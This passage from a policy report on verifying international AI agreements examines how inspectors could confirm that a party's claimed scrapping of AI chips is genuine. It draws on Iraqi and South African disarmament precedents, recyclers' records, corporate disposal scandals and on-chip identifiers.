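| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | No rating | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | No rating | No rating | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | No rating | No rating | Very useful | Very useful |

These ratings are judgments, and nobody has tested them by trying to find a deliberately hidden data center. The ratings for 10,000 chips may be too optimistic. That many H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, which an ordinary factory could plausibly use, and the argument about transmission lines applies to sites at least ten times larger. In the worked case, 12,000 hidden chips in a single building would be near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. The 2,000 chips with no recycler's record would draw only 1.4 megawatts.

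The party's declared data centers are also a much better hiding place than a disguised factory. They already run 88,000 chips and have the power, cooling and staff to do so. Adding 2,000 would raise their electricity use by a little over 2%, which satellite monitoring couldn't distinguish from the effect of hot weather. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats hidden clusters inside known sites as a separate problem. It suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a facility's design, including during construction, to make sure it has no secret rooms.

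The same paper treats searching from outside as a supplement to its six main layers of verification, which include security features in chips, monitoring devices and whistleblower programs. It lists satellite images, open-source research and inspections of suspect sites among methods that are too limited to do the job alone or that a cheat could clearly get around. An owner could put a data center underwater or underground, or spread a training run over many small sites. For finding hidden chips, the paper rates tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction more highly, although it describes chips already in circulation as a likely challenge.

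Searches can still help by forcing a cheat to involve more people. Only a few companies know how to build underwater data centers, and any of their employees could talk. Training a leading model also takes a large staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These figures most likely exclude the people who built and maintained the data centers. A state could pick a small, loyal team and keep it under surveillance. It will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering, but it would still need technicians to install the chips.

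Aarne and Petrie propose that intelligence agencies watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits, front companies and unexplained new buildings. They point out that agencies have found secret nuclear sites before, including the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. A few thousand chips in a rented warehouse would be much less conspicuous than a reactor.

An unsuccessful search should reassure a verifier more if it was likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verifier starts with a 30% suspicion that the party is secretly running its missing chips. If a search has an 80% chance of finding a 12,000-chip data center, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to about 8%. If it has only a 30% chance of finding a 2,000-chip site, the suspicion falls only to about 23%. Even a thorough search can't rule out that the chips are in storage, because chips in crates give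 off no heat.

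## Can unwitnessed destruction be confirmed afterwards? Iraq and South Africa

International inspectors twice had to check claims of unwitnessed destruction in the 1990s. Iraq blew up, buried and melted down much of its arsenal in 1991 without letting anyone watch. South Africa took apart six nuclear weapons and told the world about them only afterwards. Inspectors in both countries had to work out from records, remains and interviews whether the government had given up everything. These cases are the closest precedents for the 12,000 missing chips in the worked case, although neither involved electronics.

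### Iraq's missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its long-range missiles and its chemical and biological weapons, and to let a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), supervise their destruction. Iraq declared 48 working missiles and destroyed them in front of inspectors in July 1991. In March 1992 it admitted it had hidden another 85, along with more than 130 warheads, and said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies quotes a 1997 letter in which Iraq told the Security Council that this destruction was "entirely unrecorded" because it hadn't expected to have to prove it.

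UNSCOM drew up a balance for Iraq's Scud missiles much like the one for chips. Iraq had imported 819 of them from the Soviet Union by 1988. A Federation of American Scientists digest of UNSCOM's reports describes what happened to them, as UNSCOM understood it in 1997.

| What happened to the missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Training and other uses before 1980 | 8 |
| War with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 |
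| Tests and development, 1985–1990 | 69 |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 93 |
| Destruction in front of inspectors, 1991 | 48 |
| Secret destruction by Iraq, 1991 | 83 |
| Unaccounted for | 2 |
| Imported | 819 |

Most of these figures rest on Iraqi documents, sometimes supported by other sources. Inspectors could not search for the 516 missiles fired at Iran. UNSCOM had better evidence for the missiles that Iraq destroyed in secret, because the wreckage was still in the ground and a key engine component carried a number. Inspectors who recovered that component could tell which missile had been destroyed. They accounted for 83 of the 85 in this way or from other evidence.

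Wreckage was also more reliable evidence than Iraq's statements. Iraq first said it had lost several missile launchers in the war with Iran, then that it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991, and then that it had destroyed four of them that October. UNSCOM returned to the burial sites in August and September 1997 and identified the remains of 14 launchers, confirming that they had been destroyed even though Iraq had changed its account of them twice.

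It was hard for Iraq to understate the 819 missiles it had imported, because a single foreign government had sold it all of them. But Iraq had also tried to build its own, and no foreign seller could confirm how many. Until August 1995 it denied producing engines, then it declared about 80 sets of major engine parts. It said it had rejected 53 sets as unfit, used 17 in tests and secretly destroyed the last ten. So accounting for 817 of the 819 imported missiles did not settle how many missiles Iraq had left. According to Hansard (1999), the British government told Parliament that year that Iraq might still be hiding a small number, and that it might have taken parts out of the others before destroying them.

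### Remains without numbers

UNSCOM had much less success confirming the destruction of components and tools from Iraq's engine program. Iraq said it had destroyed about 100 tons of material at Al Alam, a site near Tikrit, but UNSCOM could account for only 12 tons. Iraq had also melted equipment into ingots five times. Inspectors looked for an estimated 200 tons of ingots and verified 50. Iraq then said it had dumped some of the rest in rivers and canals, but UNSCOM couldn't confirm this.

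In September 1997 Iraq explained part of the gap at Al Alam. It said that in the spring of 1992 it had secretly dug up the site, removed most of the components it had already destroyed, and melted them in foundries so that UNSCOM wouldn't find out how far its engine production had got. Melting them would also have removed the evidence of the earlier destruction.

The gaps were even wider for chemical weapons. Iraq declared that the Gulf War had destroyed about 42,000 chemical munitions, most of them empty. According to figures from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, UNSCOM accepted about 34,000 of these based on physical evidence, documents and other sources, which left about 8,000 unconfirmed. Iraq also said it had destroyed about 1,000 bombs itself. UNSCOM couldn't account for roughly half of those because too little of them remained to count.

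The destruction of liquid agents was harder to verify. Iraq declared no production of the nerve agent VX until 1995, and by June 1996 it had raised its figure from 240 kilograms to 3.9 tonnes. VX and anthrax have no serial numbers, and it is hard to tell from contaminated soil how much was poured onto it. In March 2003, nearly twelve years after the destruction, Iraq was still preparing a proposal for verifying the quantities, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles, to give UN VX and anthrax* (2003). Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, listed the question among 30 that were still open. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) sets out the open questions in 173 pages.

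### How outsiders read the gaps

Many outsiders assumed that Iraq still had whatever it couldn't account for. According to the US Department of Defense, the Director of Central Intelligence said in 1992 that Iraq had kept "perhaps hundreds" of missiles, and his successor put the number at 100 to 200. UNSCOM eventually lowered the number it suspected to between 6 and 16. Claims about chemical weapons did not narrow in the same way. The digest by the Federation of American Scientists describes Iraq as "known to have" tons of VX, although the gap in UNSCOM's accounts could not show that the VX still existed.

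Some official assessments were more careful. In 1999, a UN panel cited by the Arms Control Association concluded that Iraq had lost most of its banned programs but that important issues remained. On 7 March 2003, Blix told the Security Council that to resolve the unaccounted-for items he needed credible accounts, "or the proscribed items, if they exist", according to UNMOVIC's transcript. The American and British governments were convinced the items existed and invaded later that month.

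In June, Blix (2003), in *[T]he Commission has not...found evidence of the continuation or resumption*, reported that his inspectors had never found evidence of continuing weapons programs or of significant quantities of banned items. The occupying powers could then search anywhere, and they found no stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions.

The American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, also recovered Iraq's internal papers on the missiles, which it described in *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question*, an annex to its 2004 report. The papers, which Iraq had apparently never shown to the UN, listed all 819 serial numbers. Iraq seems to have based its official declaration on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses instead of matching serial numbers, so some of its errors may have been honest.

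Even with these papers, the Iraq Survey Group considered the accounting for two missiles incomplete. One problem was a nozzle that inspectors had found in 1992 with a partly illegible number. The two most likely readings matched no missile that Iraq had ever received, and the nozzle was gone when inspectors checked the debris again in 1996. A third missile was missing from the accounts because engineers had moved its engine into another missile for a test flight. Gaps of this size can remain even when investigators control the country and have the owner's private files.

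Missing proof of destruction can therefore be evidence of possession, though not proof, and its strength depends on how often honest owners also lack records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier thinks there is a 30% chance that a party kept its missing chips, and that 90% of cheats would be unable to produce good records. If 20% of honest owners would also be unable to, missing records raise that chance to 66%. If 80% of honest owners would be unable to, it rises only to 33%. Before 2003, many people treated Iraq as though an innocent government would have kept records of what it destroyed.

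Iraq's case also weakens one argument for witnessed destruction, that owners who know the rule have no honest reason to destroy anything before inspectors arrive. Iraq knew the rule and broke it. Its motive was dishonest, but it was hiding what it used to have. Similarly, a company that had bought smuggled H100s might secretly shred them to conceal the purchase, and inspectors could not then tell it from a company that had kept them.

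UNSCOM still had good reason to be distrustful, since a verifier who believed Iraq's first declaration would have missed 85 missiles. "Unaccounted for" was the right entry for the missing VX until somebody found either the VX or a convincing explanation.

### South Africa's uranium

President F. W. de Klerk ordered South Africa's nuclear weapons dismantled in February 1990. The country had six finished weapons and parts of a seventh. Their explosive material was highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The state arms company melted the uranium down and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. The last of it arrived in September 1991, ten days before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gained the right to inspect the country's nuclear material. De Klerk kept the weapons program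 secret until March 1993, so the IAEA began checking the uranium with no official explanation of what much of it had been for.

The inspectors wanted to know whether South Africa had declared all the enriched uranium it had ever made. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how they calculated a balance for the pilot plant that had produced it. An enrichment plant doesn't create uranium-235. It divides the uranium-235 in the feed among the enriched products and a large quantity of waste, called tails, so that

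uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in enriched products + uranium-235 in tails

The inspectors could measure the enriched uranium well, but the plant's managers had considered the tails nearly worthless and had no formal program for measuring them. The balance showed an apparent discrepancy, and the IAEA did not publish the size of that discrepancy.

*Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) gives an outside estimate of the missing uranium-235, based mainly on figures that the Atomic Energy Corporation had released. South Africa had not published the amount of tails, but Cochran learned from other sources that it put the total at about 370,000 kilograms. The tails contained on average 0.456% uranium-235, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. Over the whole amount, that error comes to about 263 kilograms of uranium-235, and doubling it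 to get the usual 95% range gives 526. South Africa had said that this uncertainty was more than five times the actual discrepancy, so Cochran inferred that between 88 and 105 kilograms were missing. The lower figure is partly a guess, since it assumes that South Africa would have said "six times" if that had been true.

The discrepancy was 12% to 14% of the uranium-235 that Cochran thought the highly enriched product should contain, enough for about two more bombs. The missing uranium-235 could easily have been in the tails, as South Africa claimed. But the calculation was too imprecise to rule out a hidden stock several times larger.

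The inspectors therefore set out to estimate how much the plant could have produced instead. South Africa gave them operating records going back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required states to keep only five years' worth. The inspectors compared records of electricity consumption, equipment breakdowns and what went in and came out. They checked records at random and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. In *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, a transcript from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an analyst recalls reconstructing 15 years of operation from these records. He gave his estimate before learning what South Africa had declared, so he couldn't have adjusted it to match.

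After four more visits and a review of many thousands of records, the IAEA reported in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) that it had substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. It said it was "reasonable to conclude" that production matched the declaration. A discrepancy at a second plant, which made only low-enriched uranium, was still unresolved, and the agency gave it lower priority.

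South Africa's accepted declaration was slightly too low. According to Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, inspectors later spent years measuring small amounts of uranium in thousands of waste drums, which added a little to the declared stock.

### Why the IAEA was satisfied

South Africa had destroyed a good deal of evidence too. It finished shredding most of the weapons program's classified documents the day before de Klerk's announcement. It had no dismantling records for its first nuclear device, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons program received. It also hadn't been fully open with inspectors in 1992. When they asked to see a military site at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert, the air force let them in and described a building there as a store and workshop. The following year South Africa acknowledged that the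 site had two shafts for nuclear tests.

South Africa's cooperation was still far more useful than Iraq's. The IAEA recorded 22 inspection missions and access to every facility its team asked to visit, including some that South Africa hadn't listed. Inspectors could question engineers who had run the plant and scientists who had struggled with its chemical losses. The analyst in the PNNL transcript thinks the team would have had "no chance" without this help. Iraq, in contrast, submitted more than 2,500 pages in November 1995 as its final account of its missile program, then produced three more versions by the following July.

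Cooperation matters because it lets the verifier choose what to check. If inspectors can ask for the electricity use in any week over 15 years, a government that falsified its output must also have falsified its electricity records, and its engineers must remember the same false story. South Africa's false story about Vastrap did not undermine its uranium accounts, because inspectors had tested those against records and measurements instead of relying on the government's honesty.

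South Africa destroyed the weapons but kept the uranium, their most important ingredient, so the IAEA could audit its transfer back from the arms company and place it under safeguards. Inspectors also compared the identification numbers on surviving weapon components with the logbooks from when the weapons were built, and the numbers matched. UNSCOM had no comparable evidence for VX.

### How AI chips compare

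Chips resemble Iraq's missiles in some respects and its ingots in others.

| | Iraq's imported missiles | Iraq's chemical and biological agents | South Africa's weapons uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable items | Yes, with serial numbers | No, only volumes and weights | No, but measurable by weight | Yes, with serial numbers |
| Outside supplier records | One foreign seller | Little help with amounts made in Iraq | Little help, as South Africa enriched it | Few makers, many resellers |
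| Lasting remains | Numbered engine parts | Residue that is hard to quantify | The uranium itself | Unnumbered fragments, if anything |
| Ease of concealment | Difficult, though possible in small numbers | Easy | Easy, since it is compact | Easy |

Chips can be counted, which is a large advantage. A verifier can give any shortfall as an exact number of chips and never has to estimate a total from the composition of 370,000 kilograms of waste. Supplier records should also be better than those either inspectorate had for weapons that a state made at home. South Africa withheld the shipping documents for some of its imported uranium to protect the sellers, but a company that bought its H100s openly could hardly hide that they came from Nvidia.

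But the remains of a scrapped chip are poor evidence. The INF Treaty's drafters wanted destruction that nobody could undo, and the IAEA adopted a similar test in South Africa. It would count a component as destroyed if, among other things, rebuilding it was no faster or cheaper than making a new one. A thoroughly shredded chip meets that standard but can no longer be identified, and a smelter may have melted the fragments years before a verifier asks for them. An owner who destroyed chips less thoroughly, leaving them dead but intact in a storeroom, could much more easily prove what had happened.

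UNSCOM failed to account for 2 of the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed. At that rate, a verifier would fail to account for about 280 of the 12,000 missing chips, which would need around six weeks to reach the draft treaty's training limit. Shredded chips are more like the ingots, for which UNSCOM failed to verify three quarters of the metal. At that rate, 9,000 chips would remain unaccounted for, and they could reach the limit in little more than a day.

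Chips are also easier to hide than missiles, because a crate of H100s looks like any other crate of electronics. A Scud is about 11 meters long and needs a launcher and a trained crew, yet American officials still thought Iraq might have hidden 200 of them.

The South African case suggests checking how the chips performed before they disappeared. A data center keeps records of electricity use, computing jobs and hardware errors. If the logs show weeks of memory faults before a chip drops out of them, the owner's claim that it broke is fairly believable. The claim is less believable if 2,000 chips ran perfectly until they all stopped on the same afternoon. A verifier could also copy the PNNL analyst by estimating the fleet's expected losses before looking at the owner's figure.

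Such logs belong to the party under suspicion, and they can show only when a chip stopped working there. The verifier has to ask whoever took the chips away what happened to them next.

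## What recyclers' records can and cannot show

Owners of AI servers usually hire a recycler to take away retired servers, and each handover between the data center and the smelter normally produces a document. In the worked case, such documents cover 10,000 of the 12,000 chips the party says it scrapped.

The records begin with a pickup list, which the owner's staff and the driver sign at the loading dock. The carrier issues transport papers with the date, the destination and the number of pallets. The recycler weighs the truck on a weighbridge, loaded and then empty, to get the weight of the cargo. Workers scan or count the servers as they unload them, then log which ones they tested for resale and which they took apart. If the owner asked for destruction, the recycler signs a certificate of destruction. The recycler sells the broken circuit boards to a smelter, which weighs each load,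 measures the gold, copper and other metals in a sample, and sends a settlement statement with its payment. The recycler also invoices the owner for the work, or pays the owner a share of any sales.

| Document | Who makes it | What a verifier can learn from it | Motive to falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup list | Owner and driver | Which servers left | Strong for a cheating owner |
| Transport papers | Carrier | Date, route, number of pallets | Weak |
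| Weighbridge ticket | Recycler or public weighbridge | Weight of the load | Weak at a public weighbridge |
| Intake scan | Recycler | Which servers arrived | Strong if staff are stealing |
| Dismantling log | Recycler | What staff resold or took apart | Strong if staff are stealing |
| Certificate of destruction | Recycler | What the recycler claims to have destroyed | Strong, since customers pay for it |
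| Smelter settlement | Smelter | Weight and metal content | Weak, apart from haggling over metal |
| Invoice and bank record | Recycler and bank | Who paid whom, when and how much | Weak for the bank |

Carriers, smelters and banks have little to gain from a false scrapping claim. The smelter's weight records are particularly reliable, because it won't pay for boards that never arrived. But it may melt boards from many customers together, and it has no reason to record which boards once held an H100. Normally only the owner and the recycler record serial numbers, so the most detailed records come from the two parties with the strongest motives to falsify them.

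### Comparing the records

A verifier should collect the owner's list and the recycler's list separately, so that neither side can copy the other's. If a serial number is only on the owner's list, the server may never have reached the recycler. If it is only on the recycler's list, someone may have mistyped the number or sent a substitute server. Both lists need to use the same unit, whether servers or boards.

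Lists of serial numbers can also disagree when everyone has recorded them honestly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022) describes a case from early 2017, when Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business hired a moving company to dispose of 61 servers containing 244 hard drives. The movers' first certificate didn't identify each drive, which the bank's rules required, so the bank asked for another. The serial numbers on the second certificate didn't match the bank's own because the drives carried several numbers and the two companies had copied down different ones. Nobody could check the drives because they no longer existed, so the bank had to use information from the manufacturers to resolve the mismatch.

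Before the shredding starts, a verifier should settle which serial number everyone will record, then ask Nvidia or the server builder about any numbers that still don't match. Even if every number matches, the records can't show whether someone moved a label from one board to another.

Payments to a recycler are useful evidence because a working H100 board could sell for thousands of dollars, while the metal in a shredded one is worth very little. If a recycler says it destroyed a thousand boards but receives a large deposit from an equipment dealer the next week, the verifier should ask what the dealer bought. The owner's payments are weaker evidence because an owner can pay for work that isn't done. Morgan Stanley paid its movers to wipe hard drives throughout a project, but nobody was wiping them for most of that time.

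### What weight can show

Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. If the 10,000 chips that have recyclers' records were sent off in servers like that, the 1,250 servers would weigh 162.5 tonnes in total, or about eight full truckloads. If the weighbridge tickets added up to only 120 tonnes, the missing 42.5 tonnes would equal about 330 servers, or 2,600 chips, and somebody would have to explain where they went.

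Weight is much less useful if someone took out the valuable parts first. The table below assumes that a board with its cooler weighs 2 kilograms and a bare chip package 100 grams, both of which are guesses.

| What happened before the weighing | Missing weight | Share of 162.5 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner kept 250 whole servers | 32.5 tonnes | 20% |
| Owner kept all 10,000 boards with their coolers | 20 tonnes | 12% |
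| Owner kept all 10,000 chip packages | 1 tonne | 0.6% |
| Owner swapped 10,000 working boards for dead ones | None | 0% |

The 20 missing tonnes in the second row might be noticeable, but the owner could say it had removed drives and power supplies for reuse, or add 20 tonnes of other scrap to make up the weight. The single missing tonne in the third row would be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences in weight between servers.

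A broken board weighs the same as a working one of the same model and contains the same metals. The smelter's measurements could therefore reveal that the owner had sent a pallet of steel instead of circuit boards, but not that it had bought broken H100s cheaply and sent those instead of its own.

Inspectors can also use the total weight to check whether the recycler could have done the work in the time it claims. A shredder that handles half a tonne an hour would need 325 hours for 162.5 tonnes, or about eight weeks of ordinary shifts. If the certificates are all dated the same week, the recycler either has more than one such machine or didn't shred the servers when it claimed to. A certificate dated before the delivery is wrong regardless of how many machines the recycler has.

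### What certification covers

Owners often point out that they used a certified recycler. One widely used certification, R2, comes from the nonprofit Sustainable Electronics Recycling International (SERI). R2 recyclers must keep records of what comes in, how they process it and what goes out, according to SERI's *Summary of R2v3 Requirements* (2021). They also need a management plan for circuit boards and a flowchart of the companies that handle the boards afterward. Auditors watch the plant in operation, although one routine audit in each certification cycle may be remote. SERI also carries out its own spot inspections.

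R2 recyclers have to consider reusing devices and their components before recovering materials from them. An R2 recycler that receives a working H100 is therefore supposed to look for a way to keep it in use, unless the customer's contract forbids that. The recycler may sell the chip to a new user, with documents showing that it works and holds no data. If a party says only that it sent its chips to an R2 recycler, a verifier should think it quite likely that the working ones are still in use.

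The rules also let recyclers stop tracking equipment once it reaches another R2-certified company, so the first recycler's file may end with that company's name. Recyclers that use this option must register their chain of buyers with SERI. Resource Recycling, a trade publication, reports that the drafters struggled to balance transparency against recyclers' wish to keep their business partners secret. It also reports that SERI keeps the registered data secure. A verifier would probably need legal powers or the recycler's consent to see that data.

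In *An Auditor Guide to Incoming & Outgoing Transaction Sheets*, SERI tells R2 auditors to start with the recycler's summaries of incoming and outgoing goods, pick some shipments, and compare documents such as invoices, packing lists and bills of lading. It tells them to look closely at exports and at buyers whose names have nothing to do with recycling electronics, such as tire companies, and not to accept "used electronics" as a description, because it is too vague. This is a sensible way to check whether a recycler keeps proper records, but a recycler could pass without anyone tracing a single AI chip, because the quantity of a shipment can be a weight or a number of pieces, and auditors look at only a sample of serial numbers, where there are any.

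Two other certifications have different priorities. An environmental group founded e-Stewards mainly to stop rich countries from dumping hazardous electronics on poor ones, so e-Stewards auditors follow waste to its final destination. NAID AAA covers companies that destroy confidential data. Its auditors check things such as staff screening, building security and shredding equipment, and some of their visits are unannounced.

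Many disposal contracts also refer to SP 800-88, guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defines sanitization as making access to the data on a device infeasible for a given level of effort. In the public draft of those guidelines, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) explain that the security concern is the recorded data, not the device that holds it. Their sample certificate lists the manufacturer, model, serial number, method, tool and the name of the person who checked the result. But a recycler could follow the guidelines fully by shredding a server's drives and selling its eight H100 boards.

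Chandramouli and Hibbard also point out that if an organization loses track of devices before they reach the recycler, its certificates can show that it sanitized particular devices but not that it sanitized all of them. Similarly, if a party owned 100,000 chips, certificates for 10,000 don't show what happened to the other 90,000.

### Apple and GEEP Canada

In January 2020 Apple sued an Ontario recycler, GEEP Canada, for selling devices it should have shredded. E-Scrap News (2020) obtained the court filings. Apple's contract gave GEEP 45 days to destroy each device and required certificates of destruction. Apple also kept its own list of serial numbers. From January 2015 to December 2017 it sent GEEP 531,966 iPhones, 25,673 iPads and 19,277 watches, according to The Logic's *Apple sues Ontario electronics recycling firm claiming it stole nearly 100,000 products*.

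Apple's auditors visited the recycler's plant in August 2017 and found staff moving devices to areas without cameras, one of which held two bins of intact watches. PhoneArena's *Apple sues recycling firm seeking $22.7 million* reports that Apple then checked its serial numbers against mobile networks and found 103,845 of the devices in use. That was 18% of everything it had sent. Apple thought the true number was higher, because devices without a cellular connection wouldn't show up.

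According to Apple, GEEP's staff altered records to account for the missing weight, shipped the devices out as "copper bearings" and issued certificates for them anyway. GEEP didn't dispute that the devices were resold, but blamed three "rogue employees". Apple replied that managers were involved. Apple World Today, citing Bloomberg, later reported that the case was no longer active, so the court may never have decided who was responsible.

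Serial numbers were also a much better check than weight. Apple's claim states that at least 11,766 pounds of devices left GEEP undestroyed, and that GEEP confirmed this. That is about 51 grams for each of the 103,845 devices that Apple found in use. Even the lightest iPhone of the period weighed more than twice as much, so if the missing devices were all phones, the confirmed weight would account for fewer than half of them.

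In a similar case, Microsoft sued a Phoenix recycler in 2015 over more than 70,000 Office key cards that it had paid the recycler to destroy but that later turned up on the black market. The recycler said it had already reported an employee to the police, and the two companies settled in 2017.

### Morgan Stanley's hard drives

Morgan Stanley's worst failure began in 2016, when it closed two data centers and had the same moving company take away about 4,900 devices, including 53 disk arrays that held about 1,000 hard drives. The movers had no experience destroying data, so they worked with a specialist firm that wiped or destroyed the devices and issued certificates for those it destroyed. The firm also recorded everything in a database that the bank could read, but nobody at the bank looked at it.

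Early in the project the movers dropped the specialist and began selling the devices, unwiped, to another company. The buyer sent "certificates of indemnification", in which it stated only that it had taken possession of the equipment and accepted the risk of loss. The movers emailed these to the bank and called them certificates of destruction. If anyone at the bank had opened them, they would have seen an unfamiliar company's letterhead and no mention of destruction.

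The bank found out in October 2017, almost a year after the project ended, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say he had bought some of its drives on an auction site and could read its data. According to the SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022), the bank agreed to the $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and it has never recovered the vast majority of the devices.

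The movers had also taken 8,000 backup tapes. The bank's only evidence that they were destroyed is an email from the buyer, sent about 18 months later, which said that it had sent the tapes for incineration but had used a different lot number from the one the bank gave. A verifier who received a similar email about 8,000 AI chips would have to classify them as "unaccounted for".

Neither case involved AI chips, and both were discovered in ways that wouldn't work for them. Apple found its phones because they had connected to mobile networks, and the consultant in Oklahoma recognized the bank's data. An H100 in a hidden data center doesn't connect to a mobile network, and its memory is empty by the time anyone resells it. Both companies also had good reason to investigate once they suspected a problem. If the owner is lying about having scrapped its chips, nobody on its side will check serial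 numbers against the recycler's claims.

If recyclers had diverted 18% of the 10,000 recorded chips in the worked case, 1,800 would still exist. That rate is probably too high as an average, because the recyclers that get sued or fined tend to be the worst ones. But an average could also understate the losses at a particular recycler, since dishonest recyclers tend to divert whole batches. Morgan Stanley's movers, for example, stopped having anything wiped once they changed buyers. A verifier with time for 50 detailed checks should therefore spread them across every recycler and every year, because 50 good certificates from one plant would provide no evidence about the others.

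### Replacement parts under US export rules

Some broken chips go back to the seller instead of a recycler, and US export rules give the seller a reason to keep records of them. Exporters can use License Exception RPL to replace a broken part without applying for a new license. eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* requires the old part to be destroyed abroad or returned promptly to the supplier. Circuit boards with components mounted on them can count as parts, so a broken H100 board would seem to qualify. Exporters can use the exception for the control categories that cover AI chips, even for exports to China, according to eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*.

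The exception covers only lawfully exported equipment and allows only one replacement for each part. The replacement can't improve the machine's performance, and exporters can't use the exception to stockpile spares. A verifier could therefore ask the supplier how many replacement boards it sent and match each one to a returned or destroyed board.

The requirement for proof is much weaker. Exporters must keep a certification of destruction or return for explosives detectors, some other screening equipment and military items, but the paragraph that requires this doesn't list AI chips. The rule on replaced parts doesn't specify how to destroy them or who should witness it. General recordkeeping rules still apply, so the seller should have some paperwork, but it might be just a customer's email saying that the board is gone. A customer that lied would have a new working chip plus whatever it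 could salvage from the old one, or two working chips if the old one had never been broken.

### Recyclers that answer to the owner

Comparing an owner's records with a recycler's is useful only if the recycler might contradict the owner. Some large companies could have subsidiaries that handle their scrap, and a small recycler might depend on one customer for most of its income. A state can order a private recycler to sign any record the state wants. In any of these cases, the two sets of records would match because one party controlled both.

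The verifier can check a recycler's independence before relying on its documents. It should find out who owns the recycler, how much of its income comes from the declaring party, and whether it handled other customers' equipment during the same weeks. Other customers help because their equipment went through the same shredder and on to the same smelter. A recycler that falsely claimed to have shredded 160 tonnes of servers would need to find an extra 160 tonnes of shredded material, or take it from customers who have their own records.

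If the party is a state, it may also control the carrier, the weighbridge, the smelter and the bank. None of their documents would then be independent, however many of them agreed. Records from a smelter in another country would be much better evidence, since the shipment should also appear in that country's customs records. As with sales records, documents from before anyone proposed a treaty deserve more trust than later ones.

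### The 2,000 chips without a record

Recyclers have no record of 2,000 of the 12,000 chips in the worked case. Morgan Stanley's experience suggests that a careless owner could easily lose track of that many. In 2019 the bank retired about 500 small servers from its branches, and a few months later it found that four were missing. It then checked all its past branch devices and found that another 38 were missing. The SEC found that the bank had no certificates or chain-of-custody documents for this equipment. The bank also couldn't say how many devices had been in a New York data center it closed in 2016. As a regulated bank with customers' personal data to protect, Morgan Stanley had more reason to keep such records than many AI companies have had.

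Still, the party in the worked case kept records for the other 10,000 chips, so the verifier should ask what was different about these 2,000. If they are scattered over three years and many sites, they may be broken boards that technicians threw into ordinary scrap or sent back under warranty, and the seller's records can confirm some of the returns. If they all left one site in the same month, they would have weighed 32.5 tonnes and filled at least two trucks as complete servers, or weighed about 4 tonnes as loose boards. Either way, a carrier would have a record of the trip, and someone would have paid for it.

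The number of hidden chips could be higher or lower than 2,000. All 2,000 could be in a landfill, but some of the 10,000 certificates could also be false. A careful cheat would make sure that its hidden chips had convincing paperwork, so the gaps in the records might all have been left by honest technicians.

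## Whether a serial number identifies the chip

In the worked case, the recyclers' records for 10,000 chips would normally list label serial numbers, which are printed on a box, server or board. Even if these match the owner's list, the verifier still needs to know what each label was attached to and how easily someone could have moved it.

### Numbers on boxes, boards and chips

An eight-chip H100 server has identifiers at several levels. The shipping box and the server's case each have a label. Each of the eight boards has its own number, printed on the outside and stored in a memory on the board, where software can read it. Chipmakers usually etch codes on the package too, but these may identify a production batch rather than a single chip. The manufacturer also gives each die its own identity at the factory.

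Nvidia's standard management program, nvidia-smi, displays two identifiers for each chip. According to Nvidia's documentation, one is a serial number that matches the number printed on the board. The other, the UUID, is a long code that doesn't correspond to any label. A packing list or a recycler's intake scan will contain the serial number but not the UUID, because reading the UUID requires switching the chip on. Data centers' monitoring logs often include UUIDs, so an owner may already have a list of them.

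The table gives a rough idea of whether each identifier would still point to the same chip after three kinds of change.

| Identifier | New labels | Chip moved to another board | New firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on box or server | No | No | Yes |
| Label on board | No | No | Yes |
| Number stored on board | Yes | No | Yes, unless someone rewrites it |
| Code etched on package | Yes, unless someone grinds it off | Yes | Yes |
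| UUID shown by software | Yes | Probably | Yes, but altered software could show a false one |
| Cryptographic key in the die | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary repairs can also change which chips a server's serial number refers to. When a board fails, a technician replaces it and the server keeps its old number. After three years, two of a server's eight original boards might have been replaced. If the recycler's list of boards differs from the owner's purchase records, the verifier needs to check the repair log before accusing anyone.

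Moving a chip package to another board takes more skill, but it would defeat any check that identifies only the board. A workshop could remove 1,000 working packages, solder broken ones in their place, and send the boards to the recycler. The boards' printed and stored serial numbers would still be correct.

### The key inside the chip

A secret key that never leaves the chip is much harder to copy than a serial number, which anyone can copy. Nvidia puts a unique private key into each H100 during manufacturing, by permanently setting tiny fuses in the silicon, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip can sign messages with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't forge one.

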